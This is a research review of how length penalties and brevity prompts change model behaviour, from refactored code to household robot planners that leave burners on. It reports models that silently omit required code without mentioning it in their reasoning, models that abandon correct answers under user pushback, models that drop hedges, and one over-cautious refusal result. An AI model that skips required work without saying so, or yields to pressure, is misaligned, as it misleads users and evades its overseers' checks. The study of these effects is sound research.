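An experiment on code suggests that trained models respond to this kind of dependence. For *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a colleague trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems in early 2026. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, first with α = 0.4 and then with α = 0.6. They then asked the model to move one method out of a class, make it a separate function, and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the model wrote the new function correctly, copied the class as far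 as the method it had moved, and often stopped there, leaving out the later methods, which needed no change. When they reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, its performance recovered fully.

The training problems were all math, but the tendency to stop early carried over to code. That makes it more plausible that a planner could pick up the same tendency from tasks without a stove. The analogy is closest when the protective step comes last, because a model that stops once the required work is done would leave that step out. In the pasta plan, turning off the burner comes before putting the pasta in the bowl, so the planner would have to skip a step and continue, which the code experiment did not test.

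## What models leave out when trained to be brief

In the Qwen3-4B code experiment, the model learned under a length penalty to stop copying a class once it had made the edit the user needed. Other researchers have applied length pressure to models that answer trivia questions, refuse harmful requests or edit software. Several found losses that the usual accuracy tests missed, and a few found no loss or even an improvement. None of these studies tested planning for kitchen tasks, so they can show what models drop under length pressure but not how often a planner would leave a burner on.

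### Skimmed texts and unfinished classes

The two researchers first trained Qwen3-4B in a short run of 100 steps on 2,400 math problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward. The model's accuracy on a 2025 math competition held up, so by the usual measure the shorter responses had done no harm.

The researchers then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and concluded that there were no errors.

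With about 100 attempts per model, a ten-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on the same problems without a penalty, so the math training itself may have caused part of the drop.

The model used the quicker method from the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed how the model approached the task rather than cutting a long check short. It had not lost the ability to check each word, because it did so again when the researchers prompted it to work step by step.

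*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that a length penalty lowered a model's score on CL-bench, a test that grades answers against rubrics, from 24.6 to 20.9. Reinforcement learning had made the model's reasoning and answers much longer, and the model failed slightly more often on rubric items about avoiding made-up content. In response, its developers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until it cancelled the whole reward at 16,000. The reasoning then averaged about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began, so a model may not use all the reasoning it is allowed without penalty.

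A response may also be short because the model is guessing. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, gives two possible causes of short reasoning: the user's intent may be obvious, or the model may have guessed a popular query without using the input. A fixed penalty on length treats both the same. When the developers kept up the pressure to be brief, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to base its suggestions on the input without reasoning.

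For the code test, the researchers compared three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and one trained with a penalty for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at α = 0.6. Each version attempted every refactoring task 50 times. On the two tasks where accuracy fell most, the penalized version often left out the methods after the one it had moved. It never wrote down a decision to leave them out, and another language model that checked the reasoning for signs of the omission found none.

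The researchers consider this a mild form of laziness, since the model made every critical change and skipped only code that already existed. That reading is generous, because the request was for complete, working code, and a program that calls one of the missing methods will fail. The omitted code was not part of the edit, but the program still needed it, so it is more like the command to turn off the burner than the pointless action with the lid.

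### Where brevity did no harm

The same two researchers also looked for other damage and found less than they expected. They first tested whether shorter reasoning less often discloses what influenced an answer. The model answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether its reasoning stated that it had relied on the hint.

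When Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model switched answers, the share of cases in which they admitted the switch rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. On average, the models already admitted switching more often in shorter responses, but that explained only about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B. The researchers have no convincing explanation for the rest.

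Arora and Zanette reported the opposite, that their penalty made reasoning less faithful. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" or "professor", so a response that mentioned the professor and then claimed to ignore him counted as faithful. When the Qwen3-4B researchers applied their own definition to Arora and Zanette's models, faithfulness rose with the penalty there too. Whether the penalty raises or lowers faithfulness therefore depends on what counts as admitting an influence. The rise is also compatible with the silent omissions in the code test, because a model can disclose a hint it used and still not mention work it skipped.

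The length penalty changed how models refused more than how often they refused. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalized models gave more curt refusals, which take only a few words, and fewer refusals with an explanation. The overall compliance rate changed only slightly, rising for some models and falling for others.

Finally, the researchers took 100 single-message conversations from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and compared the answers of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. A judge model looked for confident errors, confusion, hostile tone and the wrong amount of information. The results for the two models were nearly identical. But this is weak evidence about dropped warnings. The last category combined answers that said too little with those that said too much, so a drop in one could hide a rise in the other. And if the penalty removed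 a needed warning from 2% of answers, a sample of 100 would contain about two cases.

### Shorter answers, misplaced confidence

Lamparth and colleagues compared length penalties by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general chat prompts. They used one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained with four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, and capped responses at 256 tokens.

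They then gave each model 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free answer) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
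| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. With the strongest penalty, the model's stated confidence was 84%, but only 41% of its answers were right. Its confidence also became less useful for judging which answers to trust, as the last row shows.

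The runs with λ = 0 stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and most changes at λ = 4 are too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model, one set of prompts and one judge model for the trivia answers. Still, a developer who tracked only MMLU would have concluded that the penalty saved 34 tokens per response without harming performance.

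Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the model dropped its hedges. A phrase like "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens, and reward models tend to score confident statements higher, so under a length penalty, leaving the phrase out raises the score in two ways. They did not test this directly, and it does not obviously explain why fewer answers were right. If they are right, a hedge resembles a protective step, since it guards the user against an error and the question does not ask for it.

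They also found that agreeing with a user takes fewer words than objecting. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. The responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training runs, a length penalty did not make models significantly more agreeable, even though agreeing takes fewer words. When a user pushed back on a right answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger one.

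The direction of a side effect is generally hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same form of penalty to three other models and produced a different fault, over-cautious refusals.

Corrections for length bias in the reward model can also remove useful content. Bu and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested two such corrections. One balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in the data, and the other used a two-output design like ODIN's. Each weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

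### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Developers usually check a length correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the original and corrected reward models, then comparing how well each model's scores agree with human preferences. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

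The reason is that training does not act on the test set. It acts on the starting model's own outputs, and what it changes depends on which features go together in them. The proof uses a simplified setting in which the features of an output follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In that setting, if a correction takes *g* points per unit of length out of the reward, the average of any other feature changes by

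change in feature = −g · cov(feature, length) / β

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the feature rises and falls with length in the starting model's outputs.

Suppose two planners receive the same length correction, with g/β = 1. The first planner's longer plans usually contain more protective steps, and the covariance between plan length and the number of protective steps is 0.5. The second planner's longer plans contain more filler, but the average number of protective steps is the same at every length, so the covariance is 0. The correction lowers the average number of protective steps by 0.5 in the first planner and leaves it unchanged in the second. A fixed test set gives the same result for both, because neither planner wrote the plans in it.

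The proof gives four starting models the same correction. The outcomes are the three mentioned earlier (improvement, overcorrection and a new bias) and a fourth, improvement with a new bias. The test set is identical for all four models, so any score computed from it is the same. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four cases apart by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing the true quality and the other features of their outputs. This works only for features that developers measure. For a planner, they would have to measure whether each plan includes turning off the burner.

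The proof does not apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval, because that benchmark scores answers the trained model wrote. But it gives each model a single score, which doesn't show how other features changed. A planner that dropped both filler and a protective step could still score higher, if the gain from the first outweighed the loss from the second.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They had a small model write 64 answers to each prompt and used each of five reward models to choose the best one. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and there the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On math problems,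 the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues did better by removing the verbosity direction from a reward model's activations. This correction brought the correlation among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt closer to zero in all five reward models, and four of the models picked answers that won more comparisons than before.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Another twelve improved the trained model's outputs, but the papers did not report what happened to other features. For the remaining thirteen, the papers did not measure the trained model's quality. The corrections did not necessarily fail, but a side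 effect such as a lost safety step could have gone unnoticed in most of them.

### Telling a model to be brief

A developer can also ask for brevity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. This doesn't change the model, so it isolates what a model leaves out when it has less room. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models on questions written from reliable and unreliable sources, including satirical news sites. Each model answered under neutral instructions and under instructions such as "Answer the question briefly".

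One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The correct response is that none did and that the story is satire. Models resisted misinformation less well when instructed to be concise. The change was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest drop was 20%.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity removes the nuance or justification that a model needs to reject a false claim. When a user asks for a country in a question that assumes something false, correcting the question takes words the user did not request. Leaving out this correction is more like leaving out a protective step than most omissions in the research on brevity are, although the harm is a false belief rather than a fire.

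Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared telling a model to be brief with training methods that shorten its reasoning. Four tests measured how often a model refused harmful requests, completed harmful multistep tasks, and admitted that the given text did not answer a question, and how accurately it answered questions in 29 languages. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

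| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Completes harmful tasks (lower is safer) | Admits a question is unanswerable | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| Prompt: "Be concise." | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 |
| DPO with safety included | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

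L1 trains a model by reinforcement learning to match a target length or stay under it. For the version that matches the target, Li, Lou and colleagues give the reward as the task reward minus a penalty for each token above or below the target. After L1 training, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by about ten points, although the model became slightly better at admitting that it could not answer. Zeng and colleagues did not compare L1 with the same training without the length term. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so part of the drop may be unrelated to length.

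The losses also depended on the model. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, L1 changed refusals by less than two points. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it left refusals almost unchanged but lowered the model's recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to as low as 34.6%.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, a form of DPO that includes safety in the training objective, shortened reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks with much smaller losses. It raised refusals from 30.5% to 34.8% on one DeepSeek model and from 71.5% to 82.2% on another. Shorter reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe, at least when developers train for both. However, all these tests measure whether a model refuses or admits ignorance, not whether it adds a warning or a check to a task it carries out.

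A brevity instruction has also caused trouble in a commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which reads and edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt on April 16, 2026, to make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy. The line limited the text between tool calls, the commands the agent issues, to 25 words. It limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

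Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. It had told users that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the 3% drop may understate the effect or be partly due to those other changes.

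The instruction limited only the agent's commentary, not its code or commands, but its work still got worse. A limit on a planner's commentary could also make its plans worse, even if its action list is exempt. Anthropic has not described which tasks failed, so the drop could reflect weaker reasoning, skipped checks or both.

Earlier, on March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Internal tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, but users found the agent less capable, and the company reversed the change on April 7. In both cases, tests that the company considered adequate before release missed or understated a drop in quality that users noticed.

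### From refactored code to protective steps

The code result makes it plausible that a length penalty could remove protective steps from robot plans, but it is far from demonstrating it. The strongest evidence is that a habit learned on math problems carried over to code. The reasoning showed no sign of the omission, so a developer monitoring a planner's reasoning for decisions to skip safety steps might find none.

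The missing methods were already in the user's file, however. The model may have omitted them as redundant, and a user who noticed the gap could paste them back. A command to turn off a burner has no such copy, so if the planner leaves it out, the burner stays on until someone notices. A model that skips redundant text may therefore still include an action that nothing else in the plan performs.

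The request also differed. The user had asked for the complete code, and the model left out part of it. Users rarely ask a planner to turn off the burner, which could make that step easier to drop. However, dropping the burner command saves only about fifteen tokens, while leaving out a few methods can save hundreds.

A model that stops early drops only what comes at the end. The pasta plan's two protective steps come before its last required action, so stopping early could not remove them without also removing that action. The spelling test is a better guide to omissions in the middle of a task, because the model reached the end of the text but checked it less thoroughly. However, that test lacked a control for the math training, and its effect was smaller.

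The refusal results may also be a limited guide to robot plans. The penalized models kept refusing harmful requests but explained themselves less, so the penalty shortened a safety behavior without removing it. A planner can only keep or drop a step like "turn off the burner," which has no shorter form.

The researchers picked the two refactoring tasks because accuracy had fallen most on them. These tasks show how the omission happens but not how often it would happen across coding tasks, let alone household ones. The researchers used a model with 4 billion parameters and don't know whether their findings extend to larger models.

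The most informative detail for robot plans is that, after the reordering, the penalized model wrote out the later methods when one of them needed an edit, so it was still responding to what the request required. A planner might likewise keep or drop the step of turning off the burner depending on whether it treats a cold stove as part of cooking pasta.

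## Household planners: training for short output and the steps they omit

Shi and colleagues trained a household planner with and without a length term but did not count the protective steps in its plans. Other groups have counted the protective steps that planners omit in simulated homes, but they tested finished models without varying the length pressure in training.

### How SymPlan learned to write short plans

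SymPlan, a system from Shi and colleagues, turns the open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B into a planner for BEHAVIOR's household tasks. SymPlan's checker doesn't simulate physics, so it can score a plan in milliseconds, fast enough to supply the reward during training.

The small planner's supervised examples are the shortest outputs from a larger model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, that earn a strict pass. On held-out tasks from BEHAVIOR's full set of 1,000, the larger model earns a strict pass 92.8% of the time. If it does about as well on the training tasks, most of its samples pass, and the training examples are chosen from these by length alone.

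In reinforcement learning, the planner then writes eight responses per task. Its length reward follows Yuan and colleagues' Short-RL, including the correctness gate. Shi and colleagues keep the gate because length pressure applied too early can remove useful planning steps, but the gate protects only the steps that the checker tests.

The formula also comes from Short-RL and measures each response against the shortest and longest strict passes known for its task. Shi and colleagues changed the tolerance band to 200 tokens if at least half of the eight responses pass and 400 tokens if fewer do, a schedule they call GroupAdapt. It needs no separate estimate of difficulty because the checker has already scored the responses.

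Suppose the shortest known passing response for a task has 180 tokens and the longest has 1,500. If the task counts as easy, a response of up to 380 tokens receives the full reward of 0.5. A response of 381 tokens receives 0.35, and one of 999 tokens receives −0.12. If the task counts as hard, a response of up to 580 tokens receives the full reward.

The wider band probably applied to few tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised planner passed 76.3% of the held-out task instances on all ten attempts and failed 1.0% on all ten, so most tasks would have counted as easy from the start.

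The shortest plan that has passed so far remains the standard for length as training continues, so a pasta plan that leaves the burner on could keep setting that standard. However, the length band leaves ample room for the two protective steps.

The table compares the three versions trained with reinforcement learning. They all started from the same supervised planner and differ only in the length term.

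| Length term | Strict passes, 1,000-task set | Strict passes, 100-task set | Tokens per response, 1,000-task set | Tokens per response, 100-task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 94.3% | 999 | 1,253 |
| Fixed 200-token band | 96.9% | 95.2% | 194 | 242 |
| Band of 200 or 400 tokens | 97.3% | 94.0% | 207 | 251 |

The held-out part of the larger set has 194 test episodes, so the rise from 96.2% to 97.3% is about two episodes. On the smaller set, the adaptive band did slightly worse than no length term. Cutting responses by about four fifths did almost no harm on the measure the reward was built on, but the data don't show that it helped.

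### What the shorter responses left out

The length term saved 792 tokens per response on the larger set. The supervised planner had issued about 16 commands per plan, averaged over the one-armed and two-armed robots. At the earlier guess of 15 tokens per command, those commands would take about 240 tokens. Deleting all of them would save no more than that, so at least 70% of the saving must have come from reasoning or other text.

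The remaining 207 tokens, however, are too few for 16 commands of 15 tokens each. Either a command takes fewer than 13 tokens, or the trained planner issues fewer commands than before. Shi and colleagues do not report command counts after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which from their results. At ten tokens per command, the action list would take up about 160 of the 207 tokens. In either case, the planner has little reasoning left to cut, and any further cuts would have to come mostly from its actions.

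The tolerance band makes such a saving less likely. An average response of 207 tokens falls inside the 200-token band if the task's shortest known pass has at least 7 tokens, as it does for every realistic task. The length reward therefore put no pressure on a typical response by the end of training, though it did earlier, when responses were still long.

In the example with 180 and 1,500 tokens, each token beyond the band lowers the reward by about 0.0008 points. A 13-token burner command lowers it by 0.01 and a 150-token paragraph of reasoning by 0.11, so the planner gains much more by cutting the paragraph. If it still dropped the burner command during this phase, nothing in the reward would restore the command later.

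Choosing the shortest plan has no tolerance band, so it could remove protective steps more easily. The table gives the average number of commands per plan on the larger set, which is some evidence on this point.

| Model | One-armed robot | Two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, which wrote the examples | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitating the shortest passing plans | 18.4 | 13.8 |

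Imitating the shortest plans barely changed the average length of the action lists. This counts against the worst case in the earlier shortest-of-eight calculation, in which the burner step alone decides which plan is shortest. The amount of reasoning probably decided it more often. But the averages could easily hide the loss of a rare step. If one task in ten involved a burner and the planner never turned it off, the average would fall by only 0.1 commands, which is less than the differences in the table.

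The length of a plan can vary widely without affecting the goal. Two other models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both satisfied about 97% of the goal predicates, but Kimi used 12 commands per plan on average and DeepSeek used 25. Some of DeepSeek's extra commands may be protective steps, and others may be unnecessary trips or repeated actions, but the checker does not distinguish between them.

SymPlan's simplified world also has fewer burners than a real kitchen. The action library for the larger set includes a "heat" command whose only listed effect is that an object becomes hot. A planner that uses it can warm food without turning anything on, so it has nothing to turn off. In the smaller set, the planner can reach every goal without a command to switch a device off, so no goal requires a cold stove.

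The same gap can appear in new tasks. SymPlan can build a task from a video and a written description, deriving the goal condition from the description. A second model then checks the syntax, the objects, the starting facts and whether the goal is achievable. None of these checks covers whether the robot leaves the scene safe. If the description is only "cook the noodles", the goal condition will probably cover nothing more.

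Shi and colleagues measured one ability that their household reward did not cover, solving math problems, and it got worse with a length term. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the planner trained without a length term answered 37.8% correctly, compared with 25.6% for the fixed band and 30.0% for the adaptive band. Scores on an easier competition fell by five to seven points, and scores on MATH barely changed. The AIME scores average three attempts at each problem, so the 12-point drop with the fixed band is only 11 answers out of 90 and could partly be chance. Still, the planners differed only in the length term, and the losses appeared in work that the checker never scored. The checker does not score protective steps either.

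### Post-cautions in IS-Bench

Lu and colleagues measured omissions directly with IS-Bench, in which a model controls a simulated robot one action at a time. Before each action, the model sees five camera views, the list of objects, its past actions and the formal goal condition. The 18 available actions include switching a device off, so a missing command can't explain why a stove stays on.

Besides post-cautions, the benchmark has pre-cautions, which the robot must satisfy before a risky action. Moving an oil bottle away from the burner before lighting it is an example. Lu and colleagues ran each model with three prompts:

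- a general reminder to consider safety hazards
- an instruction to identify the risks first and then plan around them
- a list of the safety conditions, which the model must satisfy

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed and the percentage of safety conditions it met. In cells with three numbers, the numbers follow the order of the prompts above.

| Model | Tasks completed, general reminder | Tasks completed safely, general reminder | Tasks completed safely, conditions listed | Pre-cautions met | Post-cautions met |
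|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 16.7 / 44.8 / 94.1 | 81.5 / 79.4 / 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 58.8 | 30.3 / 62.9 / 100.0 | 90.5 / 84.9 / 89.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 66.3 | 23.5 / 51.7 / 91.2 | 82.4 / 82.7 / 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 | 33.8 | 65.0 | 21.9 / 32.4 / 87.9 | 66.2 / 82.0 / 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 19.4 / 52.7 / 89.8 | 53.2 / 73.3 / 80.0 |

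GPT-4o's gap between 81.3% and 33.8%, the benchmark's most striking result, overstates how often planners leave burners on. A single violation makes a task unsafe, and GPT-4o met only one in six pre-cautions. It met about four in five post-cautions, the type that includes turning off the stove. Post-cautions also include closing cabinets and fridges, putting cleaning tools away and keeping chemicals apart from food, so even that figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o turned off the burner.

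The samples are also small. The commercial models' completion rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that Lu and colleagues ran them on 80 tasks rather than all 161. The published rates also fit about 80 triggered post-cautions for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rise from 81.5% to 90.0% would then be a difference of about seven post-cautions, which could be chance. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are too large to be chance.

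The prompt includes an instruction to output "done" if past actions have completed the task, which encourages the robot to stop early. When the goal condition is only that the noodles are cooked, a model that follows this instruction exactly would stop while the stove is still on. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still met most post-cautions, so they often do more than the goal condition requires. However, every version of the test included some safety reminder, and a planner without one might do worse.

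Asking the models to reason about risks before planning raised pre-cautions for all five models in the table, but post-cautions rose clearly only for the two that had started lowest, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If a weaker planner depends on written reasoning to include a step such as turning off the stove, a length penalty that removes the reasoning could also remove the step. SymPlan's 8-billion-parameter planner is probably closer to the weaker models in this respect, but nobody has tested it on IS-Bench.

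The extra reasoning lowered task completion by an average of 9.4 percentage points across all the models that Lu and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models missed about one post-caution in ten even when the prompt listed the conditions. These omissions can't come from overlooking the hazard, since the prompt named it. Some may come from runs that failed partway, because the post-caution score includes unsuccessful tasks.

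### Hazards that planners recognize but leave in place

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues asked whether models act on hazards they can identify. SafetyALFRED adds six hazards to simulated kitchens, including a lit burner, an open fridge and an open cabinet. In one test, the model acts as a safety judge and reports any hazard in the scene. In the other, it chooses the robot's next action during a household task. The researchers supply the correct history of actions at every step, so earlier mistakes can't keep the model from reaching the hazard.

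The models in the table received a text description of the scene along with the image. In each pair, the first number is the share of cases in which the model identified the hazard, and the second is the share in which it took the right action to remove it.

| Model | Lit burner | Open fridge | Open cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% | 77% / 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 ER | 99% / 98% | 90% / 99% | 60% / 17% |
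| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 100% / 71% | 10% / 15% | 16% / 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 100% / 44% | 32% / 8% | 14% / 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 100% / 2% | 16% / 13% | 9% / 3% |

The burner results for Qwen 2.5 VL 32B are the clearest example of a model identifying a hazard but not acting on it. The model identified nearly every lit burner when asked about hazards but almost never turned one off when planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned off every burner when it had the text description. With only the image, it still identified every lit burner but turned off just 29%. The researchers tested Gemini on only 100 examples to save money, so each of its percentages is based on about 17 cases.

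The planners omitted protective steps even though their prompt included an instruction to remove all hazards before starting the task and an example in which a robot removed a different hazard.

The recognition scores also need some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87% of the scenes into which the researchers had inserted none. Reporting a hazard in every scene would not have earned a perfect score, since a correct answer had to name the inserted hazard, but the model was clearly quick to report one.

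Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that models put completing the task ahead of removing hazards. Their breakdown of wrong actions supports this for fridges and cabinets. When a model failed to close the fridge, 54% of its wrong actions put the task's object in its destination. When it failed to close a cabinet, the most common mistake was to move toward an object mentioned in the task. The pattern was different for burners, where half of the wrong actions picked up an unrelated object and another 22% switched off the wrong thing. Many of these planners seem to have tried to deal with a hazard but chosen the wrong action.

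The paper also reports a trade-off between safety and task success, because safe but unsuccessful runs outnumbered safe and successful ones. But most runs were unsuccessful, so this comparison is weak evidence of a trade-off. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the text description, 63% of successful runs were safe (27 of every 43), as were 63% of unsuccessful ones (36 of every 57). For Qwen 3 VL 32B, 48% of successful runs were safe, compared with 33% of unsuccessful ones. In these figures, runs in which the planner removed the hazards were no less likely to succeed.

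The researchers then gave the planner a second copy of the model as a safety judge and added the judge's report to the planner's prompt. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, this raised the rate at which the planner removed dangerous objects from microwaves from 0.7% to 71.1%, but lowered the share of burners it turned off from 71.2% to 43.7%. Two other Qwen models also turned off fewer burners with the judge, while the remaining six open models turned off more.

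The researchers lit these burners when they set up the scene, whereas the pasta planner lit its burner itself. The pasta burner should be easier to keep track of because lighting it is already in the planner's list of past actions.

### Four explanations for a missing step

A planner can omit a protective step even when its action set includes the command for it. The planner may have failed to detect the hazard or interpreted the instruction literally, its examples may have lacked the step, or length pressure in training may have taught it to leave the step out.

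*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of 5,558 samples that pair an instruction with an image, divides a robot's reasoning into understanding the task, perceiving the scene, making the plan and choosing the detailed actions. A planner may omit a protective step because it reads the instruction literally, which is an error in the first stage, or because it doesn't notice a hazard, which is an error in the second. Length pressure and examples that lack the step can both change how the planner writes a plan, so tracing an omission to the planning stage would not show which of them caused it.

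The four explanations do make different predictions:

| Cause | Steps most likely to be missing | What should happen if the prompt lists the hazards | What should happen if training has no length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed hazard | Those against hazards that are hard to see | Most steps return | No change |
| Literal reading | Those that neither the instruction nor the goal mentions | Steps return if the prompt requires them | No change |
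| Examples without the step | Those absent from the examples | Some steps may return | No change |
| Length pressure | Protective steps and filler alike | Some steps may return | Steps return |

Failure to notice hazards explains the pre-caution results well. GPT-4o met 16.7% of pre-cautions when given a general reminder and 94.1% when the conditions were listed. Lu and colleagues therefore identify poor awareness of risks as the main bottleneck. Newer models still miss hazards they have to detect visually. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 438 videos of household hazards and found that current models often overlook important objects and struggle to judge when an event happens. However, it covers monitoring a robot rather than planning for one.

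The same explanation is weaker for the burner. A planner's action history records that it turned the burner on, so it doesn't need to see the stove. Lu and colleagues give a similar reason why a written description of the opening scene helped less with post-cautions than with pre-cautions. In SafetyALFRED, the models that identified nearly every lit burner still left many of them on.

The explicit list in IS-Bench is also limited as evidence because it includes both a description of the hazards and an instruction to satisfy the safety conditions. An improvement could therefore mean that the model hadn't identified a hazard without the list, or that it had identified the hazard but hadn't inferred that the user wanted it to act. A prompt that described the hazards without instructions would help separate these explanations, but none of the three prompts does that.

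*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing literal reading. One test gives a model an instruction and a starting scene and scores whether its predicted goal state includes the safety conditions. Another asks for the sequence of actions and counts a "missing step" error when the plan omits a required safety action. The models had particular trouble ordering actions and predicting what actions require and cause. The best one, OpenAI's o1, produced a fully successful plan only 44.7% of the time. Literal reading of the goal is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models also make planning errors.

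None of these benchmarks varies the examples, but SafetyALFRED's prompt offers some evidence about their effect. It lists the actions for heating and cooling an object. The heating sequence ends with closing the microwave, while the cooling sequence ends with taking the object out of the fridge and doesn't mention closing the door. With a text description of the scene, each of the nine open models closed an open fridge in at most 21% of cases, as the explanation predicts. But the two Gemini models closed it more than 90% of the time after reading the same sequence, and the open models did no better with cabinets. The evidence is only suggestive without a second version of the prompt that includes the closing step.

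In SymPlan, the effects of the examples and of length pressure are hard to separate. The planner would learn how the larger model handles burners however the examples were chosen, and choosing the shortest plans adds length pressure. Training a planner on randomly chosen passing plans would show how much the choice matters, but Shi and colleagues did not do this.

Length pressure is the only explanation that predicts a difference between planners trained with and without a length term. IS-Bench and SafetyALFRED don't compare such planners, so their omission rates neither support nor rule out this explanation. Planners restore omitted steps when a prompt lists the hazards, but that doesn't rule it out either, because an instruction can override a habit learned under length pressure. In the spelling test, the model trained to be brief went back to checking every word when the researchers prompted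 it to.

These benchmarks are also insensitive to length pressure because the model writes one action per response in both. Turning off the burner takes a response about as long as any other action, so omitting it doesn't make the response shorter. A planner trained with a token penalty on whole plans might or might not carry the habit of skipping steps into this format. The effect of a penalty on the number of actions, as in DEPO, would be more likely to carry over. SymPlan's format is more relevant to the concern about token penalties, because its planner writes the complete action list in one response, where each extra command adds tokens.

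Some of the failures also don't look like effects of length pressure. A planner that had learned to save steps should move on to the task's next action, but the planners in SafetyALFRED that failed to turn off a burner mostly picked up unrelated objects or switched off the wrong thing. The failures with fridges and cabinets fit length pressure better, since the planner often went straight on with the task, but they fit literal reading and a strong focus on the goal just as well.

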